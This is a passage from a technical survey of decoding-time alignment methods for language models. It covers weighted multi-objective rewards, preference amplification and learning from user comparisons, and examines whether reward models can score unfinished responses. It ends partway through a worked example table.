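A value function, a reward model or a guide model steers generation toward the goal expressed in its training data. Some researchers object that no fixed goal suits everyone. If 60 per cent of labelers prefer a short answer to a detailed one and the rest prefer the reverse, a reward model fitted to their choices scores the short answer 0.405 higher, because σ(0.405) = 0.6. At λ = 5, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of the short answer by exp(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6, for every user. A more thorough search would not help the minority, because averaging has removed their preference from the score.

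Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) write in *Amulet* that preferences change with culture, context and time. A decoder can adapt by changing its scoring rule between requests or partway through a response.

The base model may already be able to write what each user wants. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* by sampling N responses and picking the one whose wording overlapped most with the user's own text. The overlap kept rising as N grew, but it levelled off almost immediately when they used a general-purpose reward model to pick the response instead. They conclude that the model has the ability and that selection is the bottleneck. Their test probably overstates the potential, because the highest of many overlap scores rises with N partly by chance.

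### Combining several rewards

The simplest way to keep an objective adjustable is to train one scorer per goal and let the user set the weights:

r_w(x, y) = Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y)

The weights w_i are usually non-negative and sum to one. The target becomes π_ref(y | x) exp(λ Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y)), rescaled to sum to one. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the value functions combine exactly as V_w = Σ_i w_i V_i. Developers can therefore train the scorers once and use them with any choice of weights.

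Mudgal and colleagues used blockwise decoding to combine two CD-FUDGE scorers, one for helpfulness and harmlessness and one for length. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone also made replies longer. Giving the length scorer a negative weight kept replies at their original length but lowered the win rate. The length reward was the logarithm of the token count divided by 1,024, so doubling a reply's length always lowered its score by the same amount. PPO or DPO would have needed a new training run for each combination.

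Huang and colleagues varied the weights on DeAL's separate harmlessness and helpfulness rewards, again using human ratings of MPT-7B-instruct's responses.

| Weight on harmlessness, helpfulness | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| 0.25, 0.50 | 43% | 40% | 67% |
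| 0, 1.00 | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| Joint reward model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

(The weights in the fourth row do not sum to one, so 0.50 may be a misprint for 0.75.)

The weights clearly control how the model responds. Each shift toward helpfulness made more responses helpful, but from equal weights onward, it also reduced the share of malicious questions that got harmless answers. The joint reward model did better than the mixtures. The mixture that was as helpful as the joint model gave harmless answers to only 43 per cent of the malicious questions.

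This is probably because fixed weights apply equally to malicious and innocent questions, while a joint model can learn to prioritize harmlessness only when it matters. The joint model's drawback is that the developer's training data fix the balance between objectives. Huang and colleagues suggest that a piecewise rule or trainable weights could replace the simple sum.

### One guide for many preferences

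GenARM's autoregressive reward models can also be combined. With one guide π_g,i per goal, the next token's probability is proportional to

π_ref(v | prefix) Π_i π_g,i(v | prefix)^(λ w_i)

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to this in *PARM*: every guide has to run for every token, and guides trained separately can conflict. For example, suppose two guides have equal weights and λ = 1. If one gives a token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.001, the token's factor is √(0.5 × 0.001) = 0.022. A token that both guides give 0.05 has a higher factor, 0.05.

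PARM trains a single guide that takes the weights as an input. It builds on LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix θ₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM inserts a small square matrix between them:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s B M(w) A

Here s is a fixed scale, and M(w) depends on the user's weights w. If θ₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, then B and A together hold 65,536 numbers and M holds only 64. One block of M is the same for all users and captures what the goals have in common. A linear layer computes another block from w. Changing w therefore changes only a few numbers per matrix, and one guide runs instead of several.

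Lin and colleagues prove that the middle matrix also makes the adaptation more expressive. At width 8, ordinary LoRA combines 8 fixed patterns of weight change, while PARM's version combines 64. They report that PARM matches the requested weighting of objectives better than GenARM does, with less computation. They also used a 7-billion-parameter guide to steer a 65-billion-parameter model.

*UniARM* argues that PARM can still entangle the features of different goals. Its guide computes one set of internal features h for all goals and then adjusts them:

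h′ = (1 + γ) h + η

The scale γ and the shift η come from a weighted mixture of embeddings (lists of numbers) that represent the goals' written descriptions. During training, the method draws random weights and fits the guide both to each goal's comparisons and to an overall label based on the weighted scores.

UniARM outperformed PARM on a safety task and an assistant task. On safety, the reported gains were 18.5 per cent in hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied the available trade-offs are, and 30.2 per cent in mean inner product, which measures how well rewards follow the requested weights. When a smaller guide steered a larger model, the gains were 9.1 and 6.8 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because both measures depend on where the reward scales start.

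Both methods are somewhat less flexible than using separate scorers. A user can choose any balance among the goals in the training data, but the developer has to train the guide again to add a goal. With separate scorers, the developer only has to add a scorer for the new goal.

### Putting rewards on the same scale

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) show in *Swiss-Knife* that a reward's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores among the candidates. A reward with a weight of one third may therefore have more or less than a third of the influence. Comparison data do not fix the scale of a reward model, so one model's scores may spread over a range ten times as wide as another's.

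Suppose three candidates have honesty scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 and harmlessness scores of 0.010, 0.005 and 0. The third is the most honest and the first the most harmless. The third candidate wins only if honesty has more than five sixths of the weight. Swiss-Knife subtracts the mean from each reward's scores and divides by their standard deviation. Both sets of scores then run from −1.22 to 1.22, and the third candidate wins if honesty has more than half the weight.

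The method writes a response one step at a time:

1. A 3-billion-parameter model, the drafter, writes seven candidate continuations.
2. Three adapters score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each adapter is a LoRA modification of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO. The score is the implicit reward of emulated fine-tuning, averaged over the tokens.
3. The method normalizes the scores and combines them using the user's weights.
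4. The candidates play a five-round tournament. Candidate i beats candidate j with probability Φ( (m_i − m_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²) ), where m is a combined score that includes the drafter's own log-probability, s is an estimate of the score's uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
5. The method draws the winner at random, favouring candidates with high tournament ratings, high rewards and low uncertainty.

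If two scores differ by 1 and both uncertainties are 1, the higher-scoring candidate wins a match with probability 0.76. If both uncertainties are 3, the probability falls to 0.59. But shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates made almost no difference, so the estimates do not identify which scores are unreliable.

Karmakar and colleagues tested seven settings of the weights on 120 prompts each and used a 32-billion-parameter language model to judge the responses. Rewarded Soups averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, and MOD mixes several models' next-token probabilities.

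| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-N | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

MOD scored highest on safety because it refused two thirds of the prompts. Every other steering method did worse overall than no steering, perhaps because Karmakar and colleagues ran them at their published default settings. The table also has no row for the unsteered drafter, which wrote all of Swiss-Knife's text, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the rewards.

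An ablation gives better evidence for normalization. On half of the prompts, removing it lowered the harmonic mean from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell the most, from 0.660 to 0.414, and safety barely changed, as the theory predicts. The honesty scores varied least, so without normalization honesty had only about 9 per cent of the influence at equal weights. But the ablation also removed the normalization between the tournament ratings and the rewards, so the drop has two possible causes.

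Changing the weights had little effect even with normalization. Honesty scored 0.649 when it had all the weight and 0.694 when it had none and the other two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, were weighted equally. The correlation between requested weights and measured results was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. The weights may have had little effect because the drafter had already learned to follow instructions and wrote seven fairly similar candidates. Swiss-Knife produced better answers on average but gave users little control over the balance between objectives, which DeAL's simple weighted sum did provide. Replacing an adapter took 0.05 milliseconds, but generation slowed from 24.5 to 2.13 tokens per second.

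### Amplifying a written preference

Many people would rather describe what they want than set weights. Adding the description to the prompt can have only a weak effect. Amulet strengthens this effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without the description. It treats each token as a separate online learning problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes a choice, scores it and improves it.

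For each token, the model runs twice. Given only the question, it produces π_ref. Given the question and a preference such as "Your answer should be creative as much as possible", it produces π_1. Amulet then refines π_1 over a number of rounds. In round t, the utility of token v is

u_t(v) = α [ log π_t(v) − log π_ref(v) ]

This is positive for tokens that the current distribution favours more than the unprompted model does. The next distribution maximizes

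Σ_{i≤t} [ Σ_v π(v) u_i(v) − κ KL(π ‖ π_1) ] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

The first part rewards tokens with high utility in all rounds so far and penalizes distance from π_1. The last term limits the change in a single round. (The paper writes λ for κ, which is not the steering strength.) Zhang and colleagues derive an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient steps:

π_{t+1}(v) ∝ exp( [ η Σ_{i≤t} u_i(v) + κηt log π_1(v) + log π_t(v) ] / (κηt + 1) )

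After the final round, the decoder samples a token, appends it and starts again at the next position.

This rule is simpler than it looks. Every distribution in the sequence has the form

π_t(v) ∝ π_ref(v) ( π_1(v) / π_ref(v) )^(c_t)

with c_1 = 1. Substituting this form into the update gives

c_{t+1} = [ ηα Σ_{i≤t} c_i + κηt + c_t ] / (κηt + 1)

The exponent depends on the settings and the number of rounds, but not on the token, the prompt or the user. With the paper's settings of α = 2, κ = 2 and η = 10, it is 1, 1.95, 2.46 and 2.80 in the first four rounds and about 5.6 in round 60. The procedure is therefore equivalent to DeRa's formula at a fixed λ, with a written instruction in place of alignment training, and a developer could compute the exponent once instead of running the loop.

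Suppose the first word can only be "Yes" or "Certainly", and the probability of "Yes" is 0.40 without a request for brevity and 0.50 with one. The probability of "Yes" is 0.60 after one update and 0.87 in round 60.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the sequence converges if η(κ + 1) is below 1, but their settings give a value of 30. When α equals κ, the exponent keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the number of rounds determines the steering strength. Most of their runs did best with 40 to 80 rounds and then got worse, which they suspect is because the method overfits to a utility that only approximates the real preference.

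The experiments covered four models, four sets of questions and four preferences: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored how well responses followed each preference. Amulet had the highest score in 75 per cent of the 64 combinations, including all those with Llama 3.1 8B. For that model, the average score on the creative preference was 0.33 without the preference, 0.34 with it in the prompt and 0.56 with Amulet. Results were weaker for the other models. When Qwen2 7B was asked to be verbose, for example, its score fell from 0.31 to 0.30.

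The method also amplifies undesirable requests. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to be sycophantic, the method raised its sycophancy score from 0.34 to 0.61.

### Learning from a user's choices

Some people cannot describe what they want but can recognize it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *T-POP* for new users the system has no information about. It shows users two responses, asks which is better and learns a reward function from their choices. Researchers call this a dueling bandit problem, in which the system has to offer good responses while also choosing pairs that reveal more about the user's preferences.

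The reward r is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which reads an embedding of the text. Each round works as follows:

1. T-POP writes the first response token by token, choosing the candidate with the highest π_ref(v | prefix) + λ r(prefix, v).
2. It writes the second response with the same score plus a bonus for uncertainty.
3. The user picks one of the two.
4. The network trains again on all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on large weights.

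The bonus is larger when a candidate differs from the first response in ways that earlier comparisons did not cover. T-POP measures this with gradients, which describe how small changes in the network's weights would affect the reward. Let d be the difference between the two texts' gradients, and V a matrix that accumulates such differences from past pairs. The bonus is proportional to √(dᵀ V⁻¹ d). Suppose past pairs differed often in length and rarely in formality, so that V has entries of 100 and 1 for these two directions. The square root is then 0.1 for a difference of 1 in length alone, and 1 for the same difference in formality.

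Most methods add the reward to a token's log-probability, but T-POP adds it to the probability itself. At λ = 1, a token with probability 0.001 can outscore one with probability 0.9 if its reward is 0.9 higher. With log-probabilities, its reward would have to be 6.8 higher. T-POP guards against implausible words mainly by considering only the most probable tokens, 40 for each response.

GPT-4o simulated the user in the experiments, choosing whichever response was more creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. The table shows average ArmoRM scores over the same questions and preferences as the Amulet tests.

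| Model | Unsteered | Preference in prompt | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

T-POP did best on average, but it could use up to 100 comparisons, whereas Amulet used one written sentence. When Llama 3.1 had to be concise on one set of questions, T-POP scored 0.56 after five comparisons, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end, while Amulet scored 0.67 without any. GPT-4o and two other language models judged both methods' responses against the unsteered model's, and the average win rates were almost identical, at 95.5 per cent for T-POP and 95.4 per cent for Amulet.

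A user could state each of these preferences in a single word, so the tests do not cover users who cannot say what is missing, for whom T-POP should be most useful.

The choice of response pairs affects T-POP's performance. After 20 comparisons, T-POP scored 0.64 with its uncertainty bonus, 0.57 when it drew the second response from a high-temperature version of the steered distribution, and 0.51 when it drew that response from the base model.

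Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the user's answers at random. With about 30 per cent reversed, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. With 90 per cent reversed, it was 0.493, even though most of the feedback then favoured long answers. An untrained reward network scored 0.451, compared with 0.39 for the unsteered model. Part of the measured gain therefore seems to come from something other than learning the user's preference.

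*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) reduces what the system has to learn by starting from a fixed set of candidate personas. Its method, ID-TAP, uses pairwise choices to find the persona that suits the user. In each round, it compares the current favourite with a challenger selected for what the comparison could reveal.

For users with a history, Ma and colleagues use past texts instead of asking questions. They train a single ranking network for all users, with 1 to 30 million parameters, that takes as input the base model's internal representations of the request, the user's past texts and each candidate response. Its training target is how closely a candidate's wording matches what the user actually wrote. On all nine datasets, it selected better responses than four general-purpose reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Using the same network to steer uncertain tokens during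 a single generation achieved only part of the gain. Because the method aims for resemblance to the user's own writing, it suits ghostwriting better than, for example, medical advice.

### Revising drafts with written feedback

Feedback can also be text. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), a reward model scores complete drafts, and the language model compares the strengths and weaknesses of a better and a worse one in writing. This comparison is called the textual loss. A further prompt has the language model turn it into revision instructions, called the textual gradient, and the model writes new drafts from them. The reward model scores these drafts, the method caches them with their scores, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit. The terms are analogies to training, but the method computes no numerical gradient and changes no weights.

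Unlike best-of-N, this procedure can use a comparison of earlier drafts to produce a new one. Its success depends on whether the language model can identify faults and use its own critiques to correct them. The feedback also comes from a reward model, so the result reflects an individual user's taste only if the reward model does.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, look for a unit of text between the token and the full response. Steering token by token requires hundreds of decisions before the final reward arrives, while revising full responses requires searching an enormous space of possible texts. Their method borrows from model predictive control, an engineering technique in which a controller plans several steps ahead, acts and then plans again.

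Text has no natural planning steps, so the method generates a response, finds intermediate parts that earned a high reward, and keeps these as subgoals for the next attempt. A subgoal might be a well-translated sentence or a fixed bug in a program. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements in translating long texts, writing long answers and programming.

### Where the preference is stored

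| Method | What changes during use | Where the preference is stored | What the user provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, PARM, UniARM | The weights on the goals | A short list of numbers | A choice of weights |
| Amulet | Nothing | The prompt | One written preference |
| T-POP | A small reward network | The network and the record of comparisons | About 20 choices for most of the gain, 40 to 60 for the best scores |
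| ID-TAP | Estimates of how well each persona suits the user | Those estimates | A limited number of choices |
| Ma and colleagues' ranking network | Nothing | The user's past texts | An existing history |
| Test-Time Preference Optimization | The drafts and written advice | The reward model | Nothing beyond the request |
| Textual Model Predictive Control | The draft and its subgoals | The source of the reward | Nothing beyond the request |

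Where a method stores a user's preference affects how easily the user can change it. Users can edit a preference stored as a weight or as a sentence in the prompt before the next request. T-POP trains on its entire record of the user's choices, so someone who has chosen short answers 50 times may need to choose longer ones about as many times to cancel the effect.

In one robustness test of T-POP, Qu and colleagues reversed about 60 per cent of the feedback in the last third of 100 rounds. The score stayed at 0.656, the same as with correct feedback throughout, which they present as resistance to errors. But a user who had started to prefer longer answers would have given much the same feedback, and T-POP would have continued to write short ones. Qu and colleagues leave long-term changes in preference to future work.

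## Whether an unfinished response can be scored

At every token, ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained only on comparisons between finished responses. Controlled Decoding avoids this mismatch by training a prefix scorer, and DeAL reduces it by using lookahead to extend the text before scoring. Steering with ARGS's scores has often improved the output, though critics argue that the scores for unfinished text may be meaningless.

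### What the training loss leaves open

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on finished responses may give a prefix any score at all. They write the reward of a text as a sum of rewards for its tokens:

r(x, y_≤t) = Σ_{i≤t} r(y_i | x, y_<i)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total rewards of finished responses, and many different sets of token rewards add up to the same total. If a response of 100 tokens has a reward of 3, each token might contribute 0.03, or the first might contribute 50, the last −47, and the rest 0. The loss is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor either.

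In their example, every prefix scores zero and the last token receives the whole reward. This reward model ranks finished responses as well as any other with the same totals. But until the last token, ARGS multiplies every candidate's probability by exp(λ × 0) = 1, so the decoder follows the base model exactly. RLHF, by contrast, generally changes the probabilities at every position.

Prefix scores could also favor the wrong token. In the earlier example about job interviews, ARGS chose "Have" over "What" because the reward model gave it the higher score. Another reward model could give every finished response the same score as this one does but swap the two prefix scores. It would have the same training loss, but ARGS would choose "What" when using it.

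The theorem concerns the loss, not the behaviour of a trained network. A real reward model uses the same weights for all texts, and a prefix that stops at the end of a sentence looks much like a short finished response. The model's scores for prefixes are therefore unlikely to be zero everywhere or completely random, but experiments are needed to show whether they are good enough to guide decoding.

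### Training on prefixes that inherit a label

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length t and assume that the prefix of the preferred response is also the preferred prefix:

−log σ( r(x, y_w,≤t) − r(x, y_l,≤t) )

Using every prefix would make the training set enormous, so only some are sampled. In a summarization test, average reward was 1.64 with as many prefix pairs as original comparisons, rose to 2.32 with one and a half times as many, and stayed about the same with more.

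A single inherited label may be unfair to the fragment, since a good opening can belong to a response that goes wrong later. Over many comparisons, however, the labels average out to a probability. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, Rashid and colleagues prove that for two prefixes a and b

σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) = P( a response beginning with a is preferred to one beginning with b )

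The score is thus a forecast, but it differs from a value function in two ways. It predicts the outcome of a comparison instead of an average reward, and, as in Reward-Augmented Decoding, the endings come from the training data instead of the base model.

When a prefix's possible endings vary widely in reward, one score per prefix may not be able to satisfy this equation, however flexible the network. Suppose prefix a leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, b always leads to 0 and c always leads to 2. Responses beginning with a win about half of their comparisons with each of the others, so the scores of b and c must both be close to that of a. But c beats b 88 per cent of the time, which requires their scores to differ by 2. Training has to compromise between these requirements.

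### Why the result is a ratio of two policies

Even a perfect scorer of this kind would not make the decoder sample from the tilted policy. At each step, the decoder uses

π(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) exp(λ r(prefix, v))

Dividing the right-hand side by exp(λ r(prefix)) does not affect the choice, because that number is the same for every candidate v. After the division, the expression is proportional to

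π_t(prefix, v) / π_{t−1}(prefix)

Here π_t is the tilted policy over texts of exactly t tokens, and π_{t−1} is the tilted policy over texts one token shorter. An ordinary conditional probability would have the same policy in the numerator and denominator. These two policies generally assign different probabilities to the prefix, because each uses the scores for texts of its own length.

The tilted policy over finished responses instead gives the next token the probability

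π_λ(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) E[ exp(λ r(x, y)) | prefix, v ]

where the average runs over the base model's completions. Like Z(x), this average is a sum over too many endings to compute exactly. Rashid and colleagues therefore regard the ratio as a necessary compromise for any decoder that works token by token.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, the safe option is worth 0.6 and the riskier one leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the base model gives the two tokens equal probability and λ = 5, the tilted policy gives the riskier token a probability of 0.79, because the exponential puts most of the weight on the reward of 1. Decoding with a perfect prefix-trained reward model would give it only 0.38, assuming the preference data contain the same endings. A perfect value function would give the same result, so Controlled Decoding has the same limitation.

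### ARGS compared with its proposed replacement

Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PARGS, on summaries with GPT-2 Large, on HH-RLHF dialogue with Llama 2 7B, and on UltraFeedback's varied instructions with Zephyr 7B. A separate reward model, trained on full responses, scored the output for 100 prompts per task.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
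| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 rated PARGS above ARGS in 73 per cent of comparisons. The gain was barely significant on instructions (p = 0.04) and not significant in dialogue (p = 0.46), where it disappeared when both methods decoded greedily. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, did far better than either method on dialogue and instructions.

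The table also supports ARGS, which beat top-k sampling on all three tasks. Part of that advantage may come from greedy decoding, since the two methods differ in their decoding rule as well as in the added reward. But Khanov and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually rated ARGS at least as highly as plain greedy decoding, which is a fairer comparison.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides further support. On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised GPT-4's average rating from 5.26 to 5.82 out of 10 for a LLaMA 7B model and from 7.05 to 7.57 for a Mistral 7B model. Scores from other reward models were less consistent. The Mistral reward model scored the steered LLaMA responses higher than the unsteered ones, at 2.94 against 1.58, but the LLaMA reward model's average score for the Mistral responses fell from 6.05 to 2.05 with steering. Prefix scores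 evidently carry some usable information in some settings, though these tests do not measure how much.

### How much a reward model can tell from half a response

Rashid and colleagues also compared an ordinary reward model's scores with human judgment. Two people looked at 40 pairs of summaries, a quarter of them complete and the rest cut at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length, and chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 80 per cent of the complete pairs, but on only 50, 43 and 50 per cent of the shortened ones. There were only about ten pairs at each length, and fewer after ties were removed, so the drop is suggestive at best.

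Larger tests gave similar results. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models of seven sizes and types on 72,000 comparisons. The models scored the preferred response higher 84 to 94 per cent of the time when given the full text, but only 48 to 60 per cent when given the first half of each response.

Unfinished responses do contain information about the final score. Nikulkov added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls each prefix's score toward the score of the finished response, as in CD-FUDGE, and the other pulls it toward the score one token later. Both penalties hold their target fixed during the update, so that prefix scores move toward the final score without distorting it. Under either penalty, the ideal score for a prefix is the expected final score given that prefix, with endings drawn from the training data.

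With these penalties, accuracy from the first half of a response rose to 84.7 per cent for a Llama 8B model and 88.9 per cent for a Qwen 32B model, while accuracy on full responses hardly changed. The gain was much smaller for a Qwen 1.7B model, from 52.3 to 57.6 per cent. When an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the new model's score dropped sharply at that token and then partly recovered, while an ordinary reward model's scores fluctuated throughout the answer. Nikulkov acknowledges that the new scores only approximate the expected final scores.

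The same tests support steering with a second language model. A reward derived from a DPO-trained model and its reference identified the preferred response from the first half 74 to 80 per cent of the time, with no special training on prefixes. On full responses, it was less accurate than the ordinary reward models.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined much shorter openings. On HH-RLHF, ordinary reward models scored the preferred response higher 57 per cent of the time after five tokens and 60 per cent after 50. They compare these figures with an ideal of 100 per cent, which they call score consistency. Under score consistency, if one finished response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a greedy search guided by scores with this property finds the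 best response.

This ideal is too strict to be useful. Suppose "Yes" can lead to the best answer or the worst, and "Perhaps" leads to an average one. "Yes" must score at least as high as "Perhaps" because the best answer is better than the average one. But "Perhaps" must also score at least as high as "Yes" because the average answer is better than the worst. The two must therefore have equal scores, which gives the search no basis for choosing between them. After only five tokens, even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about which response will turn out better.

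Xie and colleagues also found a problem with inherited labels. When they asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to compare the fragments directly, the answers matched the inherited labels less than 45 per cent of the time at five tokens and less than 65 per cent at 50. Large ordinary reward models agreed with the two language models more than 65 per cent of the time at every length. This suggests that the scores from such reward models may partly reflect how good the text looks so far, rather than how it will end.

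Their own method trains on a prefix pair only if a large reward model ranks the two prefixes the same way as the inherited label, and it gives more weight to pairs that this model scores further apart. The filter relies on an ordinary reward model to score prefixes, which is the practice in dispute. In ARGS, the new scorer raised the rate of wins and ties only from 56.3 to 57.0 per cent against an unsteered 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 52.7 to 55.3 per cent against an 8-billion-parameter one.

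### Scoring only at natural boundaries

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward model but uses it only where the text could plausibly stop. CARDS, by Li and colleagues, ends a segment just before a token the base model is uncertain about, meaning that the entropy of its next-token distribution reaches a threshold of about 3. The reward model then scores the text up to that point. Using full stops as boundaries gave slightly higher ratings in one test but required more computation.

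Li and colleagues report that on HH-RLHF, scores at these boundaries correlate strongly with scores for the full responses, and scores for fixed-length segments correlate less strongly. They conclude that an ordinary reward model approximates the value function at these boundaries. Correlation alone cannot establish that, because a score can rise and fall with the final reward without equalling the expected final reward.

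In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion with the same segmentation rule and a LLaMA 7B reward model. They generated many responses of up to 192 tokens to one prompt from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They scored each response after exactly one third of its length and again at the end of the last complete segment before that point. Both scores correlated very weakly at best with the full response's score, though the correlation was slightly stronger for complete segments.

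The two findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues appear to have pooled responses to many prompts, and some prompts lead to higher scores than others whatever the response. Suppose differences between prompts add the same component, with a variance of 3, to both the prefix score and the final score, and each score also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The pooled correlation is then 3/4, even though the prefix score doesn't help predict which response to a given prompt will score best. A decoder compares only candidates for the same prompt, so the single-prompt test by Qiu and colleagues is more relevant. But it covers one prompt, one reward model and one relatively early point in the response, so it cannot show that boundaries never help.

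A partial response's score predicts the final score better as less of the response remains. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation with the final score of 0.51 after 32 tokens and 0.97 after 96, using 50 HH-RLHF prompts and responses of at most 128 tokens. These figures may also be inflated if they were calculated across all prompts together. The 0.97 correlation is high partly because at most a quarter of the response was still missing.

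Using the scores to guide a search tests more directly whether they are useful. Qiu and colleagues generate many openings, discard the low-scoring ones and extend each of the rest in several ways. With an ordinary reward model, this search beat best-of-N in 50.5 to 53 per cent of comparisons, roughly a tie. With a reward derived from a DPO model and weighted towards early tokens, it won 63.6 per cent of comparisons at 192 tokens but had no advantage at 768.

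Quamar and colleagues had more success with an ordinary reward model. They used it to choose among 30 blocks of 32 tokens at each of four points, and compared this with best-of-30, which generates the same number of tokens. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's responses were less harmful than the unsteered model's. Choosing block by block had the higher win rate for six of eight base models. Moving samples from later blocks to the first one helped further, even though the scores are least reliable there. The opening of a response often determines whether it refuses a harmful request, so early text may be easier for a reward model to score in this task than in others.

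### Finishing the response before scoring it

*Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) avoids scoring prefixes. For each candidate token, a language model completes the response and the reward model scores the result. The theorem about arbitrary prefix scores therefore does not apply. DeAL's lookahead also avoids scoring prefixes when it is long enough to reach the end of the response.

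The main difference is that an already aligned model, such as a published DPO model, generates the completions. Like iterative value refinement, this addresses the problem that values estimated from the base model's completions can be too low for a steered decoder. In the example above, if the tilted policy at λ = 1 generates the completions, the riskier token's value rises from 0.5 to 0.73, making it the better choice.

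With Q for the average reward of these completions and π_aligned for the aligned model, the next token has a probability proportional to

π_aligned(v | prefix) exp(λ Q(prefix, v))

The aligned model therefore also replaces the base model as the source of candidates. Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding and a GPT-4 win-or-tie rate of 67.34 per cent. Some of that gain may come from starting with a better model. The ratio of rewards is as uninformative here as the percentage gain reported for ARGS.

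Chakraborty and colleagues also cover models aligned to some other reward, r′, because a user who already has a model aligned to the target reward, r, has less need to steer it. If the ideal policies for r and r′ are both tilts of the same base model at strength λ₀, their probabilities differ by a factor proportional to exp(λ₀(r − r′)). Weighting the completions by this factor would correct for the difference, but if the two rewards differ greatly, a few rare completions will dominate the average.

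### A test of the disputed scores

The arbitrary-prefix theorem, the ratio formula and the expected-score result are proofs about losses and formulas, so experiments are needed to find out how well a particular trained reward model ranks unfinished responses. Most experiments so far have compared responses that differ from the first word onward or have pooled different prompts. A token-level decoder needs to rank candidates that share a prompt and all the text already written.

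A direct test would work as follows:

1. The base model writes prefixes of several lengths for many prompts and proposes candidate tokens or blocks for each.
2. It completes every candidate many times, and a reward model scores the finished responses.
3. The researchers average these rewards for each candidate.
4. They check how well each scorer ranks the candidates, separately for every prefix.

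The scorers should include an ordinary reward model, a reward model trained on inherited labels, and a value function. If the ordinary model ranked candidates no better than chance, the critics' theoretical objection to it would hold in practice. If it did as well as the others, training on prefixes would be unnecessary for that model and task. Testing both prefixes that end at natural boundaries and prefixes that don't would also settle the disagreement over segments.

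Han and colleagues estimated the value of each partial answer from ten completions, which is too few to distinguish between similar candidates. If the rewards of completions have a standard deviation of 1, estimating the difference in value between two candidates with a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 completions of each.

A less demanding check would run ARGS normally and then again with the reward scores shuffled among the candidates at every step. The amount of steering would stay the same, but the scores would no longer belong to the right tokens. If independent judges rated the two sets of responses equally, the prefix scores would not explain why ARGS works.

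## What the sampling guarantees promise

Proofs about decoding-time methods support different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The decoder samples the best distribution for an objective defined separately at each token.
- The decoder samples the tilted policy over whole responses.
- The decoder comes close to one of these distributions even though its value function contains errors.

Mudgal and colleagues proved the tokenwise claim for Controlled Decoding, assuming the true value function is known. In practice, the value function is approximate, so the claim about errors matters most.

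### Two different optima

Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin a response with A or B. After A, the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability. After B, it is always 1. Both tokens have a value of 1, so Controlled Decoding gives each a probability of one half at any λ. At λ = 1, multiplying each response's probability by exp(λr) gives the tilted policy:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Product | Tilted probability |
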